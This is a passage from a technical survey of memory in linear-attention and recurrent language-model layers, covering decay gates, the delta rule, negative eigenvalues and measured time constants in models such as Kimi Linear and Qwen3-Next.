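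RWKV-6, or Finch, uses the same double exponential as Eagle, but its exponent depends on the input. Peng and colleagues set each channel's decay to exp(−exp(d_t)), where d_t is a learned base value plus an offset computed from the current and previous tokens. The exponent still sets the time constant, e^(−d_t) tokens, which can now change with every token.

HGRN2 has a forget gate with a learned lower bound γ for each channel, f_t = γ + (1 − γ) sigmoid(x_t). It has no separate key and uses 1 − f_t instead:

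S_t = S_(t-1) diag(f_t) + v_t (1 − f_t)^T

The table compares how easily each formula can hold or reset a memory. Its last two columns give the value of x_t, or d_t for Finch, that produces each decay, assuming r = 1 for Mamba-2 and γ = 0.9 for HGRN2.

| Model | One decay for each | Write depends on the decay | Time constant of 1,000 tokens | Fall to 0.001 in one token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random Feature Attention | head | yes | 6.9 | −6.9 |
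| Mamba-2 | head | yes | −6.9 | 6.9 |
| GLA | channel | no | 4.1 | −110 |
| Finch | channel | no | −6.9 | 1.9 |
| HGRN2 | channel | yes | 4.6 | impossible |

Mamba-2 can reset a head in one token, but it needs separate heads to hold one value while discarding another. Its predecessor, Mamba, had several decay rates within each channel. Dao and Gu gave up this flexibility for an algorithm that ran two to eight times faster and allowed states at least eight times larger. Trained Mamba-2 models can fail to forget enough on texts longer than those they were trained on.

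GLA and Finch can write to a channel at full strength while preserving its contents, so they can accumulate a sum. HGRN2 cannot, because a channel that keeps 99.9 percent of its contents takes in only 0.1 percent of the new value. If the same value arrives at every step, the HGRN2 channel approaches that value, while a GLA channel with the same decay and a key entry of 1 approaches 1,000 times that value. HGRN2 is better suited to replacing a value and then holding it, if the lower bound is small enough to allow replacement.

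Qin, Shen and Zhong (2025), in *Elucidating the Design Space of Decay in Linear Attention*, compared these formulas in otherwise identical models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. With the same formula, one decay per channel generally worked better than one per head, but one per head with a better formula sometimes performed better than one per channel. They also found that using 1 minus the decay as the key could push decays too close to 0 or 1 and significantly affect performance.

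### The lower bound in HGRN

HGRN2 takes its lower bound from HGRN, which Qin, Yang and Zhong (2023) described in *Hierarchically Gated Recurrent Neural Network for Sequence Modeling*. HGRN has a vector state, and its lower bound is zero in the first layer and rises from layer to layer. The lower layers can therefore rely mainly on nearby tokens, while the upper layers must retain information for longer. With a bound of 0.9, a channel has a retention horizon of at least 66 tokens, whatever the input.

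The bound may also make training easier, more likely because it starts the decay closer to 1 than because it increases the gradient. At x = 0, a gate with a bound of γ = 0.9 has a decay of 0.95, compared with 0.5 for a plain gate. Qin and colleagues argue that the bound helps because a sigmoid is nearly flat close to 1, so its gradient there is small. To produce a decay of 0.99, the sigmoid in a plain gate has to reach 0.99, where its slope is 0.0099, while the sigmoid in the bounded gate only has to reach 0.9, where its slope is 0.09. However, the formula then multiplies the sigmoid by 1 − γ = 0.1, so the slope of the bounded gate's decay is 0.009, slightly smaller than the plain gate's.

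On WikiText-103, HGRN reached a perplexity of 24.14, compared with 24.71 without the lower bounds and 27.70 with only the bounds as fixed decays. The input-dependent part of the gate therefore mattered more for ordinary text. The bounds were much more important on long sequences. HGRN scored 97.5 percent on Path-X, where each image has about 16,000 pixels, while the version without bounds has no score there.

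The Linear Recurrent Unit of Orvieto and colleagues has fixed decays. Its average decay was between 0.75 and 0.79 in every layer, higher than the 0.52 to 0.63 of HGRN without bounds, but its perplexity was worse, at 29.86 against 24.71. Although the two models also differ in other ways, the result suggests that choosing what to keep can matter more than keeping everything for longer.

### A time constant for each passage

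A gated head can hold its contents, let them fade or reset them, depending on the text, so the weights alone no longer determine how long a channel retains information. If a GLA channel has x = 4 throughout a story and x = −4 in the list that follows, its time constant is about 880 tokens during the story and 4 during the list.

*Mamba* (2023) proves that the simplest version of its layer is a gated cell with the update h_t = (1 − g_t) h_(t-1) + g_t u_t, where u_t is the input. The gate g_t = sigmoid(x_t) controls how much new input enters the cell. Such gating helps most clearly when the model has to copy certain tokens scattered at random among irrelevant ones. A fixed decay depends only on how long ago a token arrived, but a gate near 0 lets the cell ignore irrelevant tokens without losing what it holds. A gate near 1 clears the cell, which is useful when training joins unrelated documents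 into one sequence.

In *MetaLA*, Chou, Yao and colleagues (2024) argue that a fixed-size memory needs input-dependent decay to perform the functions of softmax attention, because it has to keep the most important tokens and forget the rest. By this criterion, RetNet cannot fully approximate softmax attention. It is unclear from this argument how much the limitation matters in practice, but RetNet scored close to GLA in the *HGRN2* comparison, which suggests that input-dependent decay makes little difference on many language tasks.

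When a task requires perfect integration, a gated model can apparently learn to approximate it. Bondaschi and colleagues trained one-layer Mamba-2 models on random sequences in which the next token's probabilities depended on the last few tokens. The best prediction comes from counting which tokens followed the same context before, with one extra count added for each outcome. If 0 followed a context three times and 1 followed it once, the estimated probability of 0 is (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 67 percent. Early and late occurrences count equally, so strong decay would distort the estimate. The models closely matched the optimal prediction throughout a test sequence, which suggests they preserved their counts with little loss. To learn the task, they needed a convolution, which combines neighbouring tokens before the write.

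Holding a value with a gate requires much less precision than holding it through feedback. For large x, a GLA channel's time constant is about 16e^x tokens, so an error of 0.1 in x changes the time constant by about 10 percent. No error in x can push the decay factor above 1, whereas the eye-position circuit has no such safeguard against slightly too much feedback.

But a gate that preserves a value also preserves any error in it. If a few channels have decays near 1 while the others fade, the state approaches a plane of slowly changing states, as it could in Eagle. In GLA and Finch, however, the next token can change which channels are slow, so the plane may last only for one passage. For a given text, the layer's state does not affect which channels are slow.

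### Products of decays

Rickenbach, Trisovic and colleagues (2025) also measured eigenvalues in trained models. Their paper, *Eigenvalues as a Metric for Memory Dynamics in Sequence Models*, cites a warning from systems theory that when the transition changes from step to step, the eigenvalues of the individual steps do not in general determine how the system behaves.

When transitions vary between steps, a state can grow even if each transition's eigenvalues indicate complete forgetting. For example, suppose a state has two numbers. Transition A replaces the first number with twice the second and sets the second to zero. Transition B replaces the second number with twice the first and sets the first to zero. Both have only zero eigenvalues, and applying either one twice erases any state. But if they alternate, starting with A from (0, 1), the state doubles at every step, becoming (2, 0),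 (0, 4), (8, 0) and (0, 16).

This cannot happen when every transition is diagonal, because each channel is then multiplied only by its own decays. Writing out the first three steps of the general update gives

S_3 = v_1 k_1^T A_2 A_3 + v_2 k_2^T A_3 + v_3 k_3^T

Each write passes through all the transitions that follow it. If these are diagonal, their product is diagonal too, and each of its entries is the product of one channel's decays. The output is therefore

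o_t = Σ_j v_j Σ_c k_(j,c) q_(t,c) G_c(j, t)

where c runs over the channels and G_c(j, t) is the product of channel c's decays from step j + 1 to step t. In the three-token example with decays of 1 and 0.5, the query (0, 1) matches only the second token, whose value has passed through one decay of 0.5, so the output is 5 × 0.5 = 2.5.

Rickenbach and colleagues state this result in Proposition 1 for any model whose transitions are diagonal or constant over time. The proposition also covers normalised attention, whose factors can exceed 1 but can offset one another in the product. In Mamba-2, every factor lies between 0 and 1, so a stored write can never regain strength.

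A channel's typical decay can therefore be a misleading measure of its memory. Suppose the decay is 0.99 on 99 of 100 tokens and 0.001 on the remaining one. The median decay is 0.99, which would leave 37 percent of an old value after 100 tokens. The actual product is 0.99^99 × 0.001, or about 0.04 percent, because the single token with decay 0.001 resets the channel, erasing nearly everything stored before it. The reset doesn't affect values written later. If it occurs at token 60, a value written at token 61 still has 68 percent of its strength at token 100.

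For a passage of n tokens, the effective time constant is n divided by the sum of |ln a| over all steps, where a is the decay at each step. This is the harmonic mean of the time constants at the individual steps, so short time constants dominate it. In the example, 99 of the 100 steps have a time constant of 99.5 tokens, but the effective time constant is about 13 tokens.

The same caution applies to measurements of HGRN. In its top layer, the median decay was 0.98 and the mean 0.91. A constant decay of 0.98 has a time constant of 50 tokens. But the product of a series of decays is at most their mean raised to the number of steps, so a channel whose decays averaged 0.91 over a passage would have an effective time constant of at most 11 tokens. The published figures combine many channels and tokens, so we cannot tell from them whether some channels stayed slow throughout or most channels were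 slow with occasional resets.

The product rule also requires the channels to stay separate. Removing an old value by its key generally mixes them, because a key usually has nonzero entries in several channels. The decays of individual channels then no longer determine what the state retains.

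## Overwriting as well as fading: the delta rule, 2021 to 2026

A gate that clears a channel also clears what other tokens had stored there under overlapping keys. The delta rule removes only what the current key retrieves. Schlag and colleagues brought it into linear attention in 2021, adapting an error-correcting rule that Widrow and Hoff published in 1960. Later papers call the resulting model DeltaNet.

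### One step of error correction

Before it writes, the layer reads the state with the new key. This returns S_(t-1) k_t, the value currently stored under that key. Half the squared difference between the stored and the new value is

L(S) = ½ |S k_t − v_t|²

and the gradient of L with respect to S is (S k_t − v_t) k_t^T. One step of gradient descent from the old state, with step size b_t, gives

S_t = S_(t-1) − b_t (S_(t-1) k_t − v_t) k_t^T

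or, with the old state collected in one term,

S_t = S_(t-1) (I − b_t k_t k_t^T) + b_t v_t k_t^T

The step size b_t is the write strength. DeltaNet computes it by applying trained weights and then a sigmoid to the token, so it lies between 0 and 1.

In the three-token example, the third token has the key (1, 0) and the value 3. With b = 1, the state already holds 2 under that key, so the error is 1. The layer corrects all of it, and the final state is (3, 5), whereas additive linear attention ended at (5, 5). With b = 0.5 throughout, the layer stores only half of each of the first two values, which gives (1, 2.5). The error at the third token is then 2, and the layer corrects half of it, which gives (2, 2.5).

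The transition has the eigenvalue 1 − b|k|² in the key's direction and 1 in every perpendicular direction. In a head with 64 key channels, a token therefore rescales the state along one direction of key space and leaves the other 63 unchanged. A key of length 2 with b = 1 would multiply the stored value by −3 at every use. Schlag and colleagues prevented this by dividing each key's positive features by their sum, which keeps the key's length at or below 1. This can make erasing weak, because a key spread evenly over 64 features has a squared length of 1/64, so even b = 1 removes only 1.6 percent of the stored value. Later versions rescale keys to length 1, which makes the eigenvalue in the key's direction 1 − b.

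### Fading by use

If m is the value stored under a key of length 1, each new write under the same key changes it to

m (new) = (1 − b) m + b v

This is a leaky average that updates only when a token uses the key. With b = 0.1, the time constant is 9.5 uses. If the key comes up once every 50 tokens and all other keys are at right angles to it, that is about 475 tokens. With b = 1, only the latest value remains.

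Storing the latest value is different from keeping a sum. Suppose a head reads a review and writes 1 for each positive word and −1 for each negative word, always under the same key. After three positive words and then one negative word, a perfect integrator holds 2. The delta rule with b = 1 holds −1, the value of the last word. With b = 0.1 it holds 0.14, or 0.20 if the negative word comes first. Overwriting suits tasks such as tracking where a character is now, but the sentiment networks' running count requires every word to keep its weight.

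DeltaNet can still approximate a sum. It can use a very small b with large values, which works as long as the key is used fewer than about 1/b times. It can also store each item under its own key and add the items when reading. For example, the query (1, 1) returns 8 from the state (3, 5). This second method runs out of separate keys once there are more items than key dimensions.

Keys in real text overlap, so a stored value also fades when tokens use other keys. Writing with a later key whose dot product with the original is c leaves a fraction 1 − bc² of the value's own contribution. For keys pointing in random directions in d dimensions, c² averages 1/d, so the delta rule acts on average like a fixed decay of 1 − b/d. With d = 64 and b = 1, the time constant is 63.5 tokens, the same as for head 1 in RetNet's default schedule. A trained model can preserve a value for longer if later keys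 overlap little with that value's key.

### Parallel training and recall

Each correction depends on what earlier corrections left in the state, which seems to force the layer to work through a text one token at a time. The algorithm in *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (2024) removed this obstacle. Within a chunk that starts from the state S_0, let u_r be the correction that token r writes under its key. Then

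u_r = b_r (v_r − S_0 k_r − Σ_s u_s (k_s · k_r))

where the sum covers the earlier tokens s in the chunk. The unknown corrections appear only in plain sums, so the layer can solve these equations together for a whole chunk and then update the state with one matrix multiplication.

Overwriting gives a moderate advantage in pure recall. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, trained single layers to recall values paired with keys, using the same state size as one layer of their language models. DeltaNet retrieved 3,442 of 4,096 pairs in a context of about 16,000 tokens, and additive linear attention retrieved 3,018. In smaller versions of the task, models with decay gates approached similar totals but learned more slowly. Success depends mainly on keeping pairs, so the task hardly tests whether a model can replace them.

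Lindqvist and Orvieto also trained language models with 340 million parameters on 15 billion tokens. They looked separately at repeated rare pairs, where a token completes a two-token sequence that is rare in general but has already occurred in the same text. The table gives each model's prediction loss relative to softmax attention, in nats (lower is better).

| Model | Decay | Delta rule | Other tokens | Repeated rare pairs |
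|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | none | yes | +0.04 | +0.18 |
| Gated linear attention | per channel | no | +0.02 | +0.22 |
| Gated DeltaNet | per head | yes | +0.01 | +0.14 |
| Kimi Delta Attention | per channel | yes | −0.02 | +0.12 |

The models that combine decay with the delta rule do best in both columns, but they still trail softmax attention when the earlier occurrence is far back. At a distance of at least 512 tokens, the gap was 0.33 for Kimi Delta Attention, compared with 0.46 for DeltaNet.

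Part of this gap comes from training. Only 1.7 percent of the tokens were repeated rare pairs, so ordinary text provides little training signal for recall. During the last fifth of training, Lindqvist and Orvieto repeated sentences within the training texts and gave more weight to predictions that benefit from long context. Together these changes closed the long-distance gap to a softmax model with standard training without any change to the state, though they made general prediction slightly worse.

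### Decay and the delta rule together

DeltaNet can replace a value only when it receives the matching key. If a text changes subject, the model has to overwrite its old contents key by key. *Gated Delta Networks* (Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh, 2025) therefore combined the delta rule with a decay gate, which can clear the whole state quickly. The resulting model, Gated DeltaNet, has one input-dependent decay a_t per head.

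According to *SWGDN* (2026), the layer first shrinks the state and then measures the error against the shrunken state. With a = 0.9 and b = 1, the three-token example ends at (3, 4.5). Because the layer measures the error after the decay, the third token stores its value, 3, at full strength. The value 5, which no later token replaced, has faded to 4.5.

The table gives the transitions of the main designs. Here a is the decay, either a single number or one number per channel, and all keys have length 1.

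| Model | Transition A_t | Added term |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | I − b k k^T | b v k^T |
| Gated DeltaNet | a (I − b k k^T) | b v k^T |
| RWKV-7 (simplified) | diag(a) − g k k^T | b v k^T |
| Kimi Delta Attention | diag(a) (I − b k k^T) | b v k^T |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | diag(a) (I − diag(e) k k^T) | diag(w) v k^T |

*MDN* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a form of RWKV-7, the 2025 successor to Finch, with separate strengths for removing, g, and writing, b. This form calculates what to remove before applying the decay. If every channel has a decay of 0.9 and g = 1, the eigenvalue in the key's direction is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, so a tenth of the old value remains with its sign reversed. Gated DeltaNet with the same settings removes the old value completely.

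Kimi Delta Attention gives each channel its own decay, as gated linear attention does. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduced it in a hybrid model with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for each token. The hybrid outperformed an identically trained model that used only softmax attention on every task evaluated, and it needed up to 75 percent less memory for keys and values. That comparison does not isolate the effect of the channel decays, but *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports a more direct test. In models with 5 to 15 billion parameters, replacing Gated DeltaNet with Kimi Delta Attention lowered the loss by about 0.02 and raised mathematics scores by about 2 to 6 percentage points.

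*Kimi K3* (2026) describes a much larger model built on the same layer, with 2.8 trillion parameters and a context of a million tokens. Its gate limits how fast a channel can fade. According to Diogenes, in *Kimi K3*, a set of notes on the model's technical report, a scaled sigmoid keeps the logarithm of each decay above −5. The limit matters because chunked training divides by products of decays. Over a block of 16 tokens, the logarithms of these products now stay above −80, so the quotients stay within numerical range. The fast matrix units can then handle every block without the separate calculation in logarithms that gated linear attention needs.

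The limit hardly affects what the model can remember or forget. A decay factor of e^(−5) leaves 0.7 percent of a channel's contents, so two tokens with that decay are enough to reset it. Slow decay is still possible, because the logarithm can come as close to zero as the gate allows.

### Erasing without writing

In Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention, b controls both how much of the old value is erased and how much of the new one is written. A token therefore cannot add to a stored value without erasing part of it, and it cannot delete a value without writing a new one, unless the new value is zero.

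*Gated DeltaNet-2* (Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz, 2026) replaced b with two gates. The erase gate e has one entry per key channel and controls which parts of the key are used to read the old value. The write gate w has one entry per value channel. When all entries of both gates equal the same b, the update is the same as in Kimi Delta Attention. If the channels also share one decay, it is the same as in Gated DeltaNet.

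An erase gate near 0 and a write gate near 1 are useful for integration. With these settings and no decay, the three-token example ends at (5, 5), as in additive linear attention, while an erase gate of 1 gives (3, 5). The same head can therefore add to a total at one token and replace a value at the next. RWKV-7 can do this too, by setting g near 0 and b near 1. Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and found that Gated DeltaNet-2 did best overall against Gated DeltaNet, Kimi Delta Attention, Mamba-2 and Mamba-3. The clearest gains were in finding several keyed items in long texts. Success on those tests depends on keeping associations apart, so we cannot infer from them whether the trained heads use the gates to accumulate sums.

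### Why the decays no longer simply multiply

Diagonal transition matrices all have the channel axes as eigenvectors, but a delta-rule transition matrix has the current token's key as an eigenvector, so its eigenvectors change from token to token.

Suppose tokens with the keys (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) alternate, all with b = 1 and value zero. Each transition erases one direction and preserves another perfectly, so its eigenvalues are 0 and 1. A state of (0, 1) passes through the first transition unchanged. The second turns it into (−0.48, 0.36), and the next use of (1, 0) removes the −0.48. Each round leaves 36 percent of the state, so less than a thousandth remains after seven rounds. The state decays even though every transition has an eigenvalue of 1, because the two keys' transitions preserve different directions.

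Part of the earlier analysis still applies to Gated DeltaNet. In *Complex KDA*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) point out that a decay shared by all channels factors out of the product of transitions. A head's retention is therefore the product of its decays times the combined effect of its removals. Removal with b between 0 and 1 cannot lengthen any vector, so the product of decays is an upper limit on retention.

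In Kimi Delta Attention, decay and removal commute only if the channels that the key uses have equal decays. If the decays differ, removal can move contents between slow and fast channels. In an example with decays of 1 (slow) and 0.5 (fast), a token has the key (0.6, 0.8), b = 1 and the value zero. An old state of (0, 1), with everything in the fast channel, decays to (0, 0.5), and removal changes it to (−0.24, 0.18). Some of the fast channel's contents are now in the slow channel, with the opposite sign. An old state of (1, 0) becomes (0.64, −0.48), so part of the slow channel's contents moves to the fast channel, where the next decay halves it. The channel decays therefore do not determine how long each channel's contents last. They only set an upper limit, since the fraction of the state that is retained cannot exceed the product of the largest decay at each step.

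Separate erase gates remove even this limit. With no decay, a key of (0.6, 0.8) and an erase gate of (1, 0), Gated DeltaNet-2 turns the state (1, −1) into (0.64, −1.48). This lengthens the state by 14 percent, even though the transition's eigenvalues are 0.64 and 1. Siems and colleagues note that RWKV-7's transitions can also lengthen the state.

### Eigenvalues below zero

When b is between 0 and 1, the eigenvalue in the key's direction, 1 − b, is also between 0 and 1. In *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) extended the range of b to 2, so the eigenvalue can fall to −1. At b = 2 the transition is a reflection, which reverses the sign of what the key retrieves without changing its size.

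A sign flip lets a head compute parity, which is whether a sequence of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. A perfect integrator could count the ones, but the precision it needs rises with the count. After 1,000 ones, it would have to distinguish 1,000 from 1,001. A head with negative eigenvalues can instead store the number 1 under a key. Each time the input is 1, the head uses that key with b = 2 and a value of zero, so the stored number alternates between 1 and −1 however long the sequence is. When the input is 0, the head uses b = 0, which leaves the stored number unchanged.

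Grazzi and colleagues proved that a linear recurrent network with finite precision can solve parity at every length only if some transition has an eigenvalue that is negative or complex. They trained diagonal models on sequences of up to 40 bits and tested them on lengths from 40 to 256. Models with eigenvalues between 0 and 1 scored no better than chance, while those with the range extended to −1 scored perfectly. Extending the range did not harm ordinary language modelling in models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, and it improved DeltaNet's predictions on code and mathematics.

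Slow fading alone cannot provide this ability. Eigenvalues of 1 and −1 both have an infinite time constant, but the first holds a value while the second reverses its sign with each use. A larger write strength b also no longer always means faster forgetting. Erasure is complete at b = 1, but at b = 1.9 the eigenvalue is −0.9, so the stored value fades with a time constant of 9.5 uses, the same as at b = 0.1. As with additive memory, nothing pulls a slightly wrong value back to 1 or −1.

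To count modulo 3, the state has to pass through three positions before it returns to the first. A rotation by 120 degrees does this, whereas a flip returns the state after two steps. Two reflections in succession make a rotation, and *DeltaProduct* (2025) obtains the reflections by applying several delta-rule steps per token, which takes extra computation. Complex KDA, Siems and colleagues' extension of Kimi Delta Attention, needs less computation. It lets the channel decays range from −1 to 1, so that the decay supplies one reflection and the delta rule the other. With decays of −1 and 1, b = 2 and a key at 60 degrees to the first channel's axis, the state turns by 120 degrees. Standard Kimi Delta Attention has only real eigenvalues and cannot rotate its state in this way. Complex KDA trained at 96 to 97 percent of the standard version's speed but performed about the same on language.

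*Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) examines a DeltaNet that had learned to follow shuffled variables through Python sessions. One head in layer 12 set b close to 2 at most tokens, and its keys occupied far fewer dimensions than those of any other head. Restricting that head's eigenvalues to the range from 0 to 1 sharply reduced the model's accuracy, while the same restriction on any other head in the layer made no difference. The model had learned to track the variables with this one head, which used a small set of directions and preserved their contents by reflecting them instead of leaving them unchanged.

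### The state as a model trained while it reads

Designers usually describe the state of these models as an associative memory that learns during reading. Its weights are the entries of S, each token is a training example with the key as input and the value as target, and b is the learning rate. Huang and colleagues list the loss that each update reduces. The delta rule reduces the squared error, while additive linear attention reduces −(S k) · v, which has no minimum, so the state can grow without limit. Decay comes from adding a penalty of ½(1 − a)|S|², whose gradient step multiplies the state by a. This is called weight decay in neural-network training, a form of regularisation that keeps weights small.

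This reading and the integrator reading describe the same equations, so they predict the same output for a given layer, but they lead to different expectations about repetition. When the same pair arrives a second time, an integrator adds it again, whereas a learner with b = 1 has no error left to correct and changes nothing. Its state is therefore the same whether a fact occurred once or ten times.

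Repetition also reduces interference between keys under the delta rule. Suppose a memory with b = 1 repeatedly stores the value 2 under the key (1, 0) and then the value 5 under (0.8, 0.6). After the first round, the query (1, 0) returns 4.72 instead of 2, because the second write disturbed the first. It returns 3.74 after the second round and 3.11 after the third. The error shrinks by 36 percent per round, and the state approaches (2, 5.67), which returns both values exactly. In a memory with decay but no delta rule, repetition leads to a stable mixture of the two values, so the interference remains. Rereading should therefore improve recall far more in a delta-rule layer than in a layer that only fades.

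If the update is gradient descent, a better optimiser might improve it. Huang and colleagues added momentum, a second matrix that accumulates past corrections with its own decay. Their models with 400 million and 1.3 billion parameters outperformed Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2. The momentum matrix is also a leaky integrator and is as large as the state, so the gain could come from better optimisation, the extra memory or both.

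The two readings of the slow directions predict different training outcomes. If decay mainly acts as regularisation, its best value depends on how soon associations go out of date and how much they interfere, and a direction may be slow only because few keys reach it. If slow directions integrate evidence over a text, inputs should keep arriving along them without erasing what is stored. Heads that integrate this way would reuse a key with a small b, or with a low erase gate and a high write gate, and their time constants should be longer when the training texts are longer.

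## How slow the decays of trained models are, 2023 to 2026

The update rules described so far allow a wide range of decays, and training determines which ones a model uses. Kimi K3's gate, for example, allows any time constant from a fifth of a token upwards. Several groups have measured the decays of trained models, by calculating them from the weights or by recording them while a model processed text.

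### Decays calculated from the weights

The measurements on the largest models come from *DASC* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Many requests to a language model begin with the same text, such as a long document, and a service can save the model's memory at the end of that text to avoid processing it again. In a hybrid model, the saved data include the state matrices of every linear-attention layer. Yu and colleagues wanted to save only the parts of these matrices that fade slowly enough to matter later.

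They examined three hybrids. Kimi Linear and Kimi K3 use Kimi Delta Attention, with a decay for each channel, in 20 of 27 and 69 of 93 layers. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next uses Gated DeltaNet, with one decay for each head, in 36 of 48 layers. In Kimi Linear and Qwen3-Next, the logarithm of a decay a is

ln a = −e^A ln(1 + e^(x + d))

where A and d are trained numbers and the model computes x from each token. Yu and colleagues replaced x with −0.3 throughout, so that each head or channel has a single decay that depends only on the weights. Kimi K3's gate has a different formula, and there they used x = 0.8, a value chosen with the help of 16 sample conversations.

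| Model | One decay for each | Median decay | Time constant (tokens) | Retention horizon (tokens) | Rank correlation with recorded decays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Linear | channel | 0.471 | 1.3 | 9 | 0.856 |
| Qwen3-Next | head | 0.969 | 32 | 219 | 0.801 |
| Kimi K3 | channel | 0.942 | 17 | 116 | 0.895 |

By this estimate, half of Kimi Linear's channels lose 99.9 percent of a write within about 9 tokens. The typical Qwen3-Next head retains a write much longer, but its time constant is still only 32 tokens, or a sentence or two.

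The estimates depend heavily on x. A channel with A = 0 and d = −3 has a time constant of 28 tokens at x = −0.3, but 404 tokens at x = −3 and 1.4 tokens at x = 3. To check the method, Yu and colleagues recorded the actual decays while the models read other conversations, which were up to about 16,000 tokens long for Kimi Linear and Qwen3-Next and up to 2,048 for Kimi K3. They averaged ln a over all tokens, which gives the effective time constant of a product of decays.

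They then ranked the heads or channels within each layer twice, once by estimated time constant and once by recorded time constant. The last column of the table gives the median correlation between the two rankings. The method is therefore fairly good at identifying the slow channels, but how slow they are is less certain, because the correlation would be just as high if every recorded time constant were ten times the estimate.

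The decays also don't include the delta rule's erasure, which shortens memory further. Consider a Kimi Linear channel with a decay of 0.999 in a head with 128 channels. If keys point in random directions and every token erases at full strength, the channel retains on average 0.999 × (1 − 1/128), or about 0.991, of its contents per token. Its time constant falls from about 1,000 tokens to 113. The time constant of a channel with the median decay of 0.471 hardly changes, so erasure mainly affects the slow channels.

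In *Muir*, Gangavarapu, Tabak and Schaefer (2026) derived a formula that combines decay and erasure in this way to predict the size of each channel's contents. The formula matched their simulations of a single head, in which the channels' average squared sizes differed by a factor of up to 52. They also pointed out that trained keys put most of their weight on a few channels at a time, so little is erased from a channel that keys rarely use.

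### Slow channels among fast ones

A median does not measure how decays vary within a head. Yu and colleagues counted "mixed" heads, which have channels on both sides of a cutoff retention horizon. With a cutoff of 16 tokens, 389 of Kimi Linear's 640 heads (60.8 percent) were mixed. Every channel faded faster than the cutoff in 215 heads and more slowly in 36. With a cutoff of 64 tokens, 98.3 percent of Kimi K3's 6,624 heads were mixed.

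These cutoffs correspond to time constants of only 2.3 and 9.3 tokens, so a mixed head does not necessarily have a long memory. The storage savings at higher cutoffs give a better idea of the slow tail. If saving only the units above a cutoff shrinks the data to a quarter, at most a quarter of the units are above it. The table lists the upper bounds that follow from the reported savings.

| Largest possible share of heads or channels with a time constant above | 2.3 tokens | 9.3 tokens | 18.5 tokens | 74 tokens |
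|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Linear | 38% | 14% | 7% | 3.5% |
| Qwen3-Next | 91% | 76% | 63% | 40% |
| Kimi K3 | not reported | 62% | 50% | 29% |

In Kimi Linear, an average head has at most four or five channels out of 128 with a time constant above 74 tokens. This is closer to a line attractor, which has a few slow directions among many fast ones, than RetNet is, where all directions of a head decay at the same rate. But the share of channels above each cutoff falls gradually as the cutoff rises, without the clear gap that separated the slowest mode of the Yelp sentiment network from the others. A time constant of 74 tokens is also short for models that read many thousands of tokens. The figures do not show how many channels have time constants of 1,000 tokens or more.

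A simulation by Gangavarapu and colleagues suggests why a mixture of fast and slow channels is useful. They gave the 64 channels of a head a range of time constants, then calculated the readout weights that minimised the error in recalling values from 2 tokens earlier and, separately, from 80 tokens earlier. The fast channels got the most weight at 2 tokens, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between weight and decay, and the slow channels got the most at 80 tokens, with a correlation of +0.83. Slow channels also hold recent values, but mixed with many older ones, while fast channels hold mostly recent values.

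Without such weighting, the slow channels tend to dominate the output because they accumulate writes over hundreds or thousands of tokens. Consistent with this, Yu and colleagues found that heads or channels with longer estimated horizons tended to have larger states in all three models, with median rank correlations from 0.44 to 0.63.

### Deleting parts of the state

A model could have slow channels without relying on them. Yu and colleagues tested whether it does by altering the saved memory and letting the model continue from the altered version.

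Their simplest task was to find one passage hidden in a long text. After the model read the text, they deleted part of its memory and then asked the question. Setting every saved state matrix to zero lowered Qwen3-Next's accuracy from 100 to 99 percent and left Kimi Linear's at 100. Deleting the keys and values saved by the softmax layers instead reduced both models' accuracy to zero. The recurrent state was therefore almost entirely redundant for this task, as long as the softmax layers could still look up the passage.

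The state mattered more in harder tasks. Yu and colleagues used five sets of questions on mathematics, science and general knowledge, and kept only the slow channels, those above a cutoff. For comparison, they kept the same number of randomly chosen channels in each layer and averaged the results over five random selections. In Kimi Linear, the slow channels did better than the random average on all five question sets at each of three cutoffs.

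Kimi Linear scored 60.7 percent with its full state on problems from the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition. It scored 60.3 percent with only the channels whose horizons were above 16 tokens, and 56.3 percent with random channels. With the cutoff at 64 tokens, the scores were 54.0 and 51.5 percent. Kimi K3 also did better with its slow channels than with random ones in all 15 comparisons, some of which tested memory for long conversations.

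The results for Qwen3-Next were mixed. Its scores stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the full-state scores whichever heads were kept, so choosing the heads well could make little difference. One possible reason is that the softmax layers again supplied most of what the model needed. The deletion also affects only the state saved from the prompt, so the model rebuilds its recurrent state as it writes an answer.

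These comparisons show that the slow channels of the two Kimi models hold more useful information than an average channel, but not that they integrate evidence. Deleting the contents of a fast channel should do less harm whatever the slow channels contain, because those contents would have vanished after a few more tokens anyway. A channel that stores a single fact would pass this test as easily as one that keeps a running total.

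Another task is closer to integration because the model must find the most common words in a long list. On lists of about 16,000 tokens, Kimi Linear scored 100 percent with its full state and 72 percent with only the channels whose time constants were above 148 tokens. The score should have dropped less if those channels had held the word counts in a usable form.

Yu and colleagues then refilled the deleted channels by having the model reread at most the last 1,024 tokens, and the score rose to 96 percent. This suggests that the deletion mainly removed recent context that the model needed to continue, rather than a total built up over the whole list. In a related task on frequent words, the score stayed at 94 percent in all three conditions. Each result comes from only 30 lists. Yu and colleagues did not search for fixed points or check whether any channel tracks a running count.

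Yu and colleagues also tested how sensitive the state is to small errors. After removing Kimi Linear's fastest channels, they rounded each remaining entry of the saved state to one of 255 levels, which changes an entry by at most 0.4 percent of the largest entry in its channel. Scores on the five question sets stayed within 1.5 percentage points of those with the full, unrounded state. The AIME score was slightly higher and the other four were slightly lower. The model therefore tolerates small errors in its memory, but this does not imply that the state corrects them as it would near a line attractor. In a slow channel, such an error fades no faster than the stored value.

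### The median and the slow tail

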